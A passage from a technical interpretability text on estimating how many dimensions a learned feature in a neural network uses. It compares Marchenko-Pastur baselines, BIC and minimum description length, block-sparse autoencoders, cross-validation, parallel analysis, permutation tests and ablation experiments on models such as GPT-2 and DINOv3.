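Ettori (2026), in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, a longer thesis on the same methods, is more cautious about the assumption. Ettori expects the bulk of the spectrum to match the law when activations are roughly mean-zero and have equal variance in all directions, but acknowledges that deep networks rarely behave like pure noise. The thesis therefore uses the law as a reference point for comparing spectra. This is reasonable for ranking spectra, but counting signal directions requires the law to hold much more exactly.

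*EigenTrack* doesn't base its argument for weak correlations on measurements, and the way it builds its data makes independence unlikely. Each row of its matrix joins one token's activations from several layers end to end, and the rows are successive tokens of the same text. Neighbouring rows therefore share context, and the columns contain successive versions of the same residual stream. The method also doesn't subtract the mean over the window, so any coordinate with a large average over tokens adds a strong direction unrelated to variation.

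A short window makes the noise baseline even less realistic. Ettori's detection results use windows of 30 tokens. With one layer of width 4,096, pure noise would produce 30 nonzero eigenvalues, and the largest would be only about 1.4 times the smallest. Adding more layers would bring them even closer together. Real text will almost never produce eigenvalues this similar, so a large distance from the baseline is expected.

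EigenTrack also misstates when a direction becomes detectable. It requires the true eigenvalue to exceed the edge, σ²(1 + √c)², but a true eigenvalue above σ²(1 + √c) is enough, because sampling pushes the observed eigenvalue higher. At c = 0.5, the two thresholds are 2.91σ² and 1.71σ². Counting observed eigenvalues above the edge is still the right procedure under the model, but it can detect weaker directions than EigenTrack's condition implies.

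Even if the eigenvalue bulk fits the Marchenko-Pastur curve perfectly, the background might not be noise, because many equally strong superposed features produce the same shape. A larger sample can distinguish the two cases, because only the spread due to sampling shrinks as n grows.

The attention outputs that Wang and colleagues measured fail this test. With 10 million independent activations in 4,096 dimensions, equal noise in every direction would keep the background eigenvalues within about 4% of their average. The measured eigenvalues instead keep falling through the tail of the spectrum, so a Marchenko-Pastur edge fitted to those activations would not mark the top of a flat background.

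## Description length as a guide to the dimension of learned blocks

Applying BIC to a group of activations assumes that someone has already separated the group from everything else the network represents. A learned dictionary does this separation itself, but researchers must still decide how many directions each dictionary entry should have. Fel and colleagues made this choice for a vision model using minimum description length, the principle from which Jorma Rissanen derived the same formula as BIC.

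### From code length to BIC

Minimum description length (MDL) prefers the model that lets us write down the model and the data together in the fewest bits. Rissanen introduced it in 1978 with what Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe as its simplest form, the two-part code:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model.

We calculate the description length of the data from the likelihood. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that for any probability distribution P, there is a code that describes an outcome z in −log₂ P(z) bits, rounded up, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Activations are continuous, so we must round them to some number of decimals, but this adds the same number of bits under every model.

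The length of the model depends on how precisely we state its parameters. Suppose we round one parameter to a grid with spacing h, within a range of length R. Stating it takes ln(R/h) nats, where a nat is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits. Rounding moves the parameter away from its best value by an average squared distance of h²/12. With curvature J per observation, this lowers the log-likelihood by nJh²/24 on average. The total cost is

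ln(R/h) + nJh²/24,

which is smallest at h = √(12/(nJ)), or about 3.5 standard errors. At that spacing the cost is ½ ln n plus terms that don't depend on n. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* gives the short version of the argument: stating a parameter more precisely than its standard error is pointless, and the standard error shrinks as 1/√n.

With d parameters, the whole description takes −ℓ + ½ d ln n nats, which is BIC with its sign reversed. In the earlier example with 200 activations, the third direction shortens the description of the data by about 7 bits, but its eight parameters take about 31 bits to state, so the whole description is shorter without it.

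The smaller penalty in sBIC fits the same picture, because the entries of a surplus column of W need less precision.

Grünwald and Roos treat the two-part code as one of several codes. The marginal likelihood defines another, so Minka's formula and sBIC also approximate description lengths. According to *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), the two-part code is generally not the most efficient, and for neural networks the rounding precision affects the trade-off between model and data.

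Choosing k by code length doesn't stop it from rising with n when the noise floor is uneven. Grünwald and Roos also warn that MDL, like Bayesian selection, can perform poorly when every candidate model is wrong.

### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers usually apply MDL with an error tolerance. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that, unlike a statistician inferring a model from noisy data, an interpretability researcher has complete access to the network, so there is no unknown noise to estimate. They therefore propose looking for the least complex explanation whose error stays below a limit the user chooses.

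Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to SAEs. To send an activation to someone who already has the decoder, we need to state which latents are active and how strongly. With L active latents out of D, and B bits for each strength, this takes at most about

L(B + log₂ D) bits.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and seven bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates at seven bits each would take 5,376 bits. The paper also reports 13,993 bits for an extreme dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. That figure multiplies the seven bits per strength by the base-2 logarithm of the dictionary size, but the formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still has the shortest description, but it is the only one of the three that loses information, as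 it explains 93% of the variance.

The comparison leaves out the decoder because its size doesn't grow with the number of tokens. At seven bits per entry, this decoder would take as many bits as the latents for about 96,000 tokens. Omitting it makes little difference over the hundreds of millions of tokens often used to train an SAE. But for one concept with a few hundred activations, the bits needed to describe the directions are the main reason to prefer a smaller k.

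Description length can also limit the number of dictionary entries. Suppose two independent features are each present in 10% of activations. A dictionary could have one entry for each feature, or three entries that never fire together: one for each feature alone and one for the pair. The three-entry version has fewer active entries on average (0.19 instead of 0.20), so its sparsity penalty is lower. But stating which entries are active takes 0.954 bits instead of 0.938, so two entries are better under MDL. If the features nearly always occur together, a separate entry for the pair saves bits. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues similarly that the word "sidewalktree" would be of little use in a language that has "tree" and "sidewalk".

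Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error on handwritten digits. A dictionary of pen strokes gave the shortest description. Narrower dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and wider ones contained nearly whole digits. This is encouraging, but every dictionary entry had one direction, so the test couldn't show how many directions a feature needs.

### Dictionaries made of subspaces

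Fel and colleagues replace single directions with blocks of k directions. They call the resulting autoencoders block-sparse featurizers. The underlying model of an activation is

x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G + ε,

where D_g is a p × k matrix with orthonormal columns that span the subspace of block g, and z_g holds the k coordinates within it. Only a few of the G blocks are active for any one activation, and the other z_g are zero. The noise ε has the same variance σ² in every direction. With one block that is always active and has Gaussian coordinates, this is PPCA without the mean.

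They derive a training objective from a prior in which each block is active with probability π, and an active block's coordinates are spread evenly over a ball of radius R. For a fixed dictionary, the most probable coordinates minimise

½‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + β × (number of active blocks),

with β = σ² ln[(1 − π)/π × volume of the ball]. For large R, the volume grows with k, so a larger block has to improve the fit more before it becomes active. The objective has no separate charge for each coordinate inside an active block. The value of β depends on the units of z, because the derivation compares the probability that a block is off with a probability density over its coordinates.

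Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so they train three approximations:

- The vanilla version learns a linear encoder and a separate decoder. It keeps the ℓ blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest and sets the rest to zero.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but makes the directions within each block orthonormal and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, with one learned scale factor.
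- The Group Lasso version shortens every block's coordinate vector by a learned threshold and removes the block if nothing remains. A penalty on the lengths keeps most blocks inactive, so ℓ can vary between activations.

All three select blocks by length alone, and rotating the directions within a block doesn't change its length. Unlike in most SAEs, coordinates can be negative, so a block can cover a whole plane instead of one wedge of it.

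### A synthetic test of recovery

To test recovery, Fel and colleagues placed 128 known shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were shapes such as circles, spheres and helices, each spanning two or three directions. The shapes' subspaces were randomly oriented, and their dimensions added up to about 237, so they had to overlap. Each of the 300,000 training activations was the sum of points from four shapes, without noise.

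For each shape, they found the block whose activity best predicted the shape's presence and measured how well that block alone reconstructed the shape's contribution. The three block-sparse methods reached an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.99 for an oracle given the true active subspaces. An ordinary SAE reached only about 0.53, even when scored using as many latents as the shape had dimensions.

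The mixture of factor analysers from Shafran and colleagues scored 0.38. It models each activation as coming from one region, so it cannot naturally represent a sum of four shapes. When Fel and colleagues instead added contributions from several of its subspaces, the score rose to 0.88. The mixture had therefore learned useful subspaces but combined them in a way that did not suit these data.

The test favours block-sparse methods because it generates activations from the model they assume. It also measures reconstruction, not the choice of k. The best vanilla configuration used blocks of four directions, although no shape needed more than three.

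### The sweep on a vision model

Fel and colleagues then trained all three versions on the last layer of DINOv3, a vision model that produces one 768-dimensional activation for each patch of an image. They used block dimensions of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 and 32, between 4,096 and 32,768 blocks, and 8, 16, 32 or 64 active blocks. After excluding the largest combinations, they had 96 settings for each version, for a total of 288 runs.

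Reconstruction improved whenever k, G or ℓ increased, so it couldn't determine the best block dimension. They chose the dimension by description length instead. Let δ be the tolerated squared error per direction, q_g the share of activations in which block g is active, v_gj the variance along its j-th principal direction when active, and w_a the eigenvalues of the covariance of the reconstruction error on held-out data. The number of bits per activation is the sum of four terms:

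| Part of the description | Bits per activation |
|---|---|
| Which blocks are active | log₂ of the number of ways to choose ℓ blocks from G |
| Coordinates in active blocks | Σ_g q_g Σⱼ ½ log₂(1 + v_gj/δ) |
| Remaining error | Σₐ ½ log₂(1 + wₐ/δ) |
| Dictionary | G k(p − k) log₂ n / (2n) |

Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which directions are active. Specifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block has four directions, this activates 64 out of 32,768 directions. An SAE with 64 active directions out of 32,768 needs 664 bits, because each active direction is specified separately. The extra bits allow the SAE to use combinations of directions that the blocks don't allow.

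Unlike Ayonrinde and colleagues, Fel and colleagues count the bits needed to describe the dictionary. They use ½ log₂ n bits for each of the k(p − k) numbers that specify the orientation of a k-dimensional subspace. PPCA's parameter count includes the same numbers. The number of dictionary bits per activation depends strongly on n, which Fel and colleagues don't report for DINOv3. For 8,192 blocks of four directions, the dictionary would add about 250 bits per activation with a million patches and 3 bits with a hundred million.

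The tolerance comes from making the activations coarser until performance on visual tasks fell. Classification and segmentation hardly changed with a 20% error, while depth estimation required an error of about 10% or less. This ties the tolerance to what the activations are used for, but not exactly, because rounding spreads error over all coordinates, whereas a small block discards particular directions completely.

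At 20% tolerance, the Grassmannian version gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four directions. The vanilla version did best with one to three, so an ordinary dictionary of single directions was sometimes best. The Group Lasso version tolerated the largest blocks but left more error to describe. Moderate block dimensions also did best at tolerances of 1%, 5% and 10%. Because the minima are shallow and the grid is coarse, Fel and colleagues consider the advantage of moderate blocks reliable, but not any single value of k.

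The best k fell as the number of blocks grew, probably in part because a wide dictionary can cover a feature with several small blocks. The sweep may also have contributed, because its widest dictionaries had blocks of at most four directions and only one setting per version used blocks of 32.

The curves also keep the number of blocks fixed as k varies, so a larger k means more directions in total. A stricter comparison would hold the total constant, for example by comparing 8,192 blocks of four directions with 16 blocks active to 32,768 single directions with 64 active. The sweep includes both settings.

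### How this differs from BIC on PPCA

The two criteria are closely related. Suppose we add a k-th direction to one block that is rarely active. Let m be the number of activations in which it is active, v the variance it adds along the new direction in those activations, and w the variance of the remaining error along that direction. The formula then gives a shorter description if

v/(w + δ) − ln(1 + v/δ) > (p − 2k + 1)(ln n)/m.

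When w = 0, the left side equals ρ − 1 − ln ρ with ρ = 1 + v/δ. This is the BIC condition for PPCA, except that the user sets the noise floor at δ instead of estimating it from the data.

The criterion becomes stricter when other features leave some error along the new direction. The description then includes both the block's coordinate and the remaining error along that direction, while PPCA describes their total once. The direction therefore has to be clearly stronger than the background, no matter how many activations there are. The next table shows the smallest worthwhile v in the limit of unlimited data when w is 20% of the reference variance that Fel and colleagues use to calculate δ.

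| Tolerance δ (share of reference variance) | Smallest worthwhile v, relative to w |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 4.8 |

Each coordinate takes more bits to encode at a tighter tolerance, which favours smaller blocks. The effect is modest because the threshold less than doubles when the tolerance is twenty times smaller. This fits the finding that moderately sized blocks did best at every tolerance.

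Under BIC, an uneven floor eventually pushes k up to p − 1 as n grows. A fixed tolerance δ prevents this. The result then depends on the researcher's choice of δ, just as capping n makes BIC depend on the choice of cap, but a tolerance based on performance is easier to justify than an arbitrary cap.

Description length also handles superposition more directly than PPCA does. It includes the bits needed to identify the active blocks and measures the error left after subtracting those blocks' contributions, so another strong feature doesn't have to count as noise.

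Fel and colleagues' criterion has the disadvantage of scoring a whole dictionary at once. All blocks have the same k, so the best value is a compromise between features that need one direction and features that need eight. BIC can select a separate k for each group. A researcher could combine the two methods by taking the activations in which one block is active, subtracting the contributions of all the other blocks, and applying PPCA and BIC to what remains. Errors in the subtraction would make the noise floor uneven again, so the researcher would still need to check k at several sample sizes.

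### How many directions a block uses

A block may not need all its directions. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun measured this by the stable rank of each block's coordinates. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even when blocks had 16 directions, and few blocks exceeded four. They conclude that most concepts in DINOv3 have two to four dimensions.

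The conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Fel and colleagues define stable rank as the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value, and apply it to the covariance of the coordinates. Taken literally, this is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the square of the largest, which is lower than the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. For the ten eigenvalues in the earlier example, the first ratio is 1.48 and the second is 2.99.

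In the vanilla and Grassmannian versions with 16 directions per block, the reported entropy-based effective rank averaged about 60% to 66% of the maximum, or roughly ten directions, although the same blocks have about three dimensions by another measure. In the Group Lasso version, the effective rank was about 17% of the maximum, or fewer than three directions, because the penalty concentrates each block's variance in a few directions.

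The study of InceptionV1, an older vision model, shows how stable rank can miss real directions. One block with 16 directions represented the orientation of curves. As a curve turned through a full circle, the block's activation moved around a loop once in one plane, twice in another and three times in a third. These planes held 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. To check that the weaker loops weren't artefacts, the researchers replaced everything except the first loop with noise of equal strength. The second and third loops then held 0.04% each.

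The feature therefore needs at least six directions. But if the variance in the first plane is split equally between its two directions, the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue is only about 3.4. An average stable rank of three reasonably describes how concentrated the variance is, but it doesn't show that three directions are enough.

### From vision to language

Fel and colleagues suggest that blocks in DINOv3 may have only two to four dimensions because vision is spatial. They also doubt that block sparsity suits language without modification, since language features may depend on time or form hierarchies. Their result is therefore poor evidence about the dimension of features in language models, where the character-count curve, for example, needs about six dimensions.

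Bilinear autoencoders provide some evidence from language. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) used them to find curved features, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. Each latent computes a quadratic function of the activation, xᵀMx, where M is a symmetric matrix. The rank of M is the number of directions that affect the latent, so a latent for a circle needs rank 2.

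In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of bilinear autoencoder on the 0.8-billion-parameter language model Qwen 3.5. They note that description length is well defined for these autoencoders, because the complexity of a quadratic function can be computed from its coefficients without any data. But they built each latent from a shared set of rank-1 parts and allowed only 0.1% of the mixing weights to be nonzero, rather than using description length to choose the latents' ranks.

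With this restriction, five directions captured most latents well, though a long tail of latents needed more. Without it, the latents consistently had high rank. The low dimensions came partly from the restriction, so they don't establish how many directions the model's own features need. The restricted latents still reconstructed activations better than rank-1 latents, which suggests that single directions miss some of the structure.

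The ranks of individual latents may also be unstable. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar penalties. Retraining the autoencoder may therefore change a latent's dimension. Jerpelea and Ananthram found a related problem with blocks, where one block can absorb several unrelated features. In either case, a short description of the activations doesn't guarantee that each dictionary entry corresponds to one feature of the network.

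## Testing selected directions with held-out data, null data and interventions

A selected direction may fit chance variation in the sample, belong to the superposed background, or be real but have no effect on the model's output. No single test detects all three problems.

### Held-out likelihood

A researcher can check a PPCA model by measuring how well it predicts new activations. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the activations into five parts, fits the mean, directions and noise floor for each k to four of them, and computes the average log-likelihood of the fifth. After using each part once as the test set, the researcher chooses the k with the highest average across the five tests. This method needs no separate penalty for the number of parameters, because a direction that fits only random variation in the training data lowers the average log-likelihood of the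 test data.

AIC uses a formula to estimate the predictive quality that cross-validation measures on held-out data, so the two methods should accept directions of similar strength. For p = 4,096 and n = 8,192, the spiked-covariance formulas imply that five-fold cross-validation adds a direction when its spike-to-noise ratio exceeds about 1.5, compared with 1.24 for AIC and 5.94 for BIC.

The scikit-learn demonstration shows an error that this method misses. It uses 500 observations of 25 variables with five real directions, and the candidate dimensions are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The standard deviation of the noise is 1 for every variable in one version, and varies across variables between 0.5 and 1.5 in the other.

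| Method | Selected k, equal noise | Selected k, unequal noise |
|---|---|---|
| PPCA, held-out likelihood | 5 | 20 |
| Factor analysis, held-out likelihood | 5 | 5 |
| Minka's formula | 5 | 18 |

When some variables are noisier than others, held-out likelihood selects the largest PPCA model available. The extra directions fit the differences in noise, and they help predict new data because a noisy variable is just as noisy in the test set. Factor analysis succeeds here only because those differences are aligned with the coordinate axes.

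Directions caused by extreme activations also pass a held-out test. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the first principal component of one set of GPT-2 activations holds 96.66% of the variance, but only 3.89% when the first position of each text is dropped. Every held-out text also has a first position, so the test would confirm a direction that hardly matters for the other tokens. In Pythia-160M, dropping first positions lowers the share only from 92.41% to 88.16%, so it isn't a general fix.

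The test set should consist of whole documents. For *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) sampled a million activations from 10,000 documents, about a hundred per document. If a researcher split such a sample by token, nearly every document would appear in both the training and the test set. Directions that only distinguish these particular documents would then improve the held-out likelihood. With 200 documents, there could be up to 199 such directions, because 200 document averages can differ along at most 199 independent directions. Holding out whole documents removes this advantage. If prompts are written from templates, the researcher should hold out whole templates.

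### Split-half stability

Another check is to fit k directions separately to two halves of the documents and compare the subspaces. If U and V are p × k matrices whose orthonormal columns span the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the k principal angles between them. The first angle is the smallest between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors orthogonal to those that gave the earlier angles.

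The average squared cosine combines the angles between two subspaces into a single score. *Keep It CALM* (2026) explains that this score is 1 when the subspaces coincide and averages k/p for random subspaces. Angles also need a random baseline. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), random ten-dimensional subspaces had a mean angle of 79.1° rather than 90°. The subspaces for a model's calibration and its expressed confidence had mean angles of 76.0° to 79.6°, so they were hardly closer than random subspaces.

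When a direction is estimated separately from two halves of the data, the two estimates are less similar to each other than either is to the true direction. If their errors are independent, the cosine between the estimates equals the squared cosine between one estimate and the true direction. Suppose 8,192 activations in 4,096 dimensions are split into two halves. The two estimates should have a cosine of about 0.83 for a direction just strong enough for BIC to select, and about 0.19 for one just strong enough for AIC. A real direction can therefore fail this test because each half contains too few activations.

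Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, ran a split-half test on 1,036 concept vectors. Each vector is the average activation for stories about a concept minus the average for stories about its opposite, so k = 1. Two vectors, each computed from eight stories per side, had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. The cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, and 0.994 to 0.995 between the two halves of the full set of 1,000.

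For a difference of averages, this cosine should be about 1/(1 + a/N), where N is the number of stories per side and a is a constant. When a is fitted to the results for eight stories, the formula correctly predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128. A small pilot can therefore show how much data a stable direction needs.

The eight-story vectors already classified new stories well. Their median AUROC, the probability that a story about the concept scores higher than one about its opposite, was 0.81 to 0.93. A direction can classify well and still differ substantially from the direction estimated with more data.

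Both halves of the full set cover the same languages, genres and story generators, so a direction that depends on this mix would still look stable. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore also left out one language, genre or generator at a time. Median AUROC on the omitted stories was at least 0.993. This is good evidence that the vectors generalise to new kinds of story, though classifying stories is an easier test than checking whether directions agree.

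For subspaces with several directions, it helps to repeat the comparison at every k. A circle has equal variance in two directions, so with k = 1 each half of the data gives an arbitrary direction in the circle's plane, and the two directions may be completely different, but with k = 2 both halves give the same plane. Poor agreement at one k and good agreement at the next suggest that the smaller k splits a group of directions with similar variance.

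*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares subspaces from different sets of sentence templates and weights each direction by its variance. Weighting by variance makes sense for judging a whole subspace, but it hides instability in the weakest direction, which is usually the one in doubt when choosing k. Comparing split halves can't reveal background directions, with or without weights, because the background is the same in both halves.

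### Parallel analysis

Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965, according to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026). It compares the data with shuffled copies that contain no shared structure. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) gives the steps:

1. Centre the activations and arrange them as the rows of a matrix.
2. Shuffle the values in each column separately, so that each row combines coordinates from different activations.
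3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and repeat the shuffle 19 times in all.
4. Keep the first direction if its singular value exceeds the largest first singular value among the shuffled copies.
5. Compare the second singular value with the second ones from the copies, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

Pure noise has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the first comparison. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) explains that shuffling leaves independent noise unchanged but destroys a low-rank signal, which exists only in the correlations between coordinates. Shuffling also preserves each coordinate's variance, so noise whose variance differs between coordinates causes less trouble than it does for PPCA.

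Strong signals can hide weaker ones from parallel analysis, though, an effect statisticians call shadowing. Shuffling removes a strong signal's correlations but leaves its variance in the copies, which raises the singular values that weaker directions must exceed. In simulations with two real signals, *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) found that parallel analysis missed the weaker one when the other was more than four times as strong. Newer versions of the method are still sensitive to large signals.

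The effect could be severe in GPT-2. If one component accounts for 96.66% of the variance and spreads it evenly over the 768 coordinates, the eigenvalues of the shuffled data are on average about 30 times as large as the real eigenvalues after the first.

A second problem is that shuffling also destroys the correlations that superposed background features produce. Suppose again that 10,000 equally strong features share 1,000 dimensions and the sample has 10,000 activations. The largest background eigenvalue should be about 2.16 times the average, compared with 1.73 in the shuffled copies, so parallel analysis would count several hundred background directions as signal.

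### Null data that keep the background

Random groups of real activations are a better null because they keep the background correlations. The researcher draws many groups that match the group of interest in size and tokens per document, and roughly in token position, then applies the same criterion to each. If BIC selects seven directions for weekday tokens and between five and eight for most random groups, the result is weak evidence of structure specific to weekdays.

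This comparison can reveal the effects of an uneven noise floor, dependence between tokens and extreme activations, because these also occur in the random groups. A narrow group needs a more closely matched control group, such as the same templates filled with other words. Otherwise weekday tokens, for example, could have a lower total k than random tokens even if they contain a real two-dimensional feature.

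Permuting labels keeps even more of the data intact, because the activations don't change. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* to study two-digit arithmetic in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. For a concept such as the last digit of the answer, they averaged the activations for each digit and computed the singular vectors of the ten centred averages, weighted by group size. They kept the leading directions whose singular values exceeded the 99th percentile from 1,000 random reassignments of the labels.

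At least one direction passed in 1,445 of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, and the median number of passing directions was nine. These directions separate the values of a concept, whereas PPCA counts all the variation in a group. In the addition task, the largest eigenvalue outside the selected subspaces averaged six to eight times the noise level, so PPCA would have counted more directions.

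Each activation in this study came from a separate prompt. When several tokens come from the same text and share a label, the permutation test should shuffle labels between whole texts, because shuffling them between single tokens would make chance differences between texts look significant.

Permuted labels can't rule out that the directions belong to a related concept. In Kumar and colleagues' data, 80% of concept pairs in addition and 90% in multiplication had subspaces closer together than random ones. They therefore removed the directions of related concepts and fitted curves such as helices to what remained. The evidence for the curve over a smooth baseline became stronger in only 253 of 1,330 cases. They classify the other 81% as inherited from related concepts. This was bound to happen for some concepts, since the last digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the factors'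 last digits.

### Whether a subspace divides into smaller features

A subspace can pass all these tests and still contain several unrelated features. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits its coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and features for different dog breeds are an example of parts that are never active together. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting each one.

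The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S = min I(a; b).

It is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index measures how often a feature f has almost no component along some direction. It is the largest value, over all directions v and offsets c, of the probability that

|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²],

with ε = 0.1. For example, if a group contains two perpendicular features that are never active together and one of them accounts for 60% of the activations, the index is about 0.6. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

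Engels and colleagues applied both indices to 1,000 clusters of SAE latents from GPT-2. They scored each cluster in planes formed by successive pairs of principal components and averaged the results. In the plane of the second and third components, the weekday cluster had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Most clusters had a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4, according to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a researcher's reading notes. The separability index therefore distinguishes the weekday cluster much more clearly. Seven equally common points on a perfect circle would have a mixture index of only 2/7, or 0.29, because a line passes through at most two of them.

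Ranking the clusters by S × (1 − M), where M is the mixture index, placed the circular features for days, months and years 9th, 28th and 15th. Another way of combining the indices placed them 8th, 105th and 12th. The indices are useful for finding candidates, but the results for months show that the ranking depends on how one combines them. The first principal component of these clusters represents the strength of the feature, so the full structure resembles a cone. PPCA could therefore correctly select three directions for a feature that looks like a circle in two of them.

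PPCA can't determine whether a subspace is divisible, because it models the data as Gaussian and every Gaussian distribution is divisible. Rotating a Gaussian to its principal axes makes its coordinates uncorrelated, which for a Gaussian means they are independent, so the separability index is zero for any k. The coordinates of points on a circle are also uncorrelated, but they depend on each other through x² + y² = R², and this dependence remains after every rotation.

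Independent component analysis (ICA) uses information beyond the covariance. It whitens the activations, then rotates them to make the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. If the data are mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian features, with no more features than dimensions, this rotation recovers the features. PPCA leaves this rotation undetermined, so a researcher could run ICA inside the k directions that BIC selects. Two independent sparse features would give two clear axes, while a circle would give none because its kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction of the plane.

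Liu and Han made ICA practical for whole layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. With a million activations, standard ICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. It succeeded on 10 after they scaled each activation to unit length and accepted a layer when 95% of its components were stable. The components had much higher kurtosis than random directions or SAE decoder directions. Human annotators labeled 127 of 150 sampled components with high confidence.

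The components also worked better than principal components, and about as well as SAE latents, when a classifier could use only a few of them. So directions with unusual distributions seem to correspond to concepts more often than directions with high variance do.

The number of ICA components doesn't estimate k. Liu and Han start with as many components as dimensions and halve the number whenever ICA fails to converge, so the final number depends on when it converges. ICA also can't return more components than dimensions, so if three sparse features share a plane, it can give at most two axes. It may also split or merge features that aren't independent, as Barez and colleagues point out.

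### Interventions on the selected directions

To find out whether a model uses a subspace, researchers change the activation inside it and observe the output. Let the columns of P be orthonormal and span the selected directions. Ablation replaces the part of an activation h inside the subspace by its average,

h → h − PPᵀ(h − h̄),

where h̄ is the mean activation. A swap inserts the corresponding part of an activation h′ from another prompt,

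h → h + PPᵀ(h′ − h).

A third option is to add random noise inside the subspace.

Engels and colleagues tested their circles with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Of 49 weekday questions, Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 correctly, so a model can have such a structure without being able to calculate with it.

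In Mistral and Llama, they trained a linear map from the five leading principal components at the weekday token to points on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. It usually had more effect than swapping all five components, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any other copy of the day.

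The plane from the SAE clusters also worked. The score is the logit (the model's raw score) of the original answer minus that of the intended new one, so lower is better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE plane reached −2.01 and a plane trained on weekday prompts reached −2.58. When the same two planes were used at layer 6, the SAE plane reached −2.32 and the other only 0.03. Because the SAE plane also worked at a layer where it was not fitted, it is less likely to be an accident of the fit.

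These results show that the circle encodes the day, but not that the model adds days by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions by ordinary addition. Asked which month is six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token around layer 18, while a circle for the answer appears there reliably only from layers 22 to 25. Swapping in the activation subspace from the prompt "6+8=" often made the model answer February.

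### Matched directions outside the subspace

An intervention needs a comparison, because a large enough change anywhere can disrupt a model. Kumar and colleagues compared each subspace with random ones of the same rank. Ablating the directions that passed their permutation test lowered accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. Ablating only the fitted curve's directions (at most five) lowered it by 7.7 points. Of the 1,330 cases, 46 passed all their tests, which required a well-supported curve that affected the output and didn't come from a related concept.

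Random subspaces of equal rank are a fairly weak control. Nine random directions in 4,096 dimensions contain about 0.2% of the variance on average, so ablating them barely changes the activation. Unselected principal components with the same total variance would be a harder test. In tests that add noise, the noise vector should have the same length inside and outside the subspace. The 73 directions found by Tang and colleagues passed a different strict test, in which restoring all the other directions recovered none of the lost accuracy.

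### Why variance doesn't measure use

For a small change δ to an activation, the output changes by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the output. If the activations have variance λ along a unit direction u, that direction contributes about

(g·u)² λ

to the variance of the output. PPCA estimates λ from the activations, but they contain no information about g. A direction with variance 0.01 and g·u = 20 contributes 4, while one with variance 1 and g·u = 1 contributes only 1. If g·u is zero, the direction has no effect however much it varies.

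*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which a small network learned to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four inputs is odd. The network got both right on every test example, but the easy feature accounted for more of the variance in its activations.

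In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) projected GPT-2's middle-layer activations onto their leading principal components and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

The last 0.1% of the variance therefore changes perplexity by a factor of three. Much of the variance in the first few directions probably comes from the first token of each text, which would make the percentages a poor guide to what matters for the other tokens.

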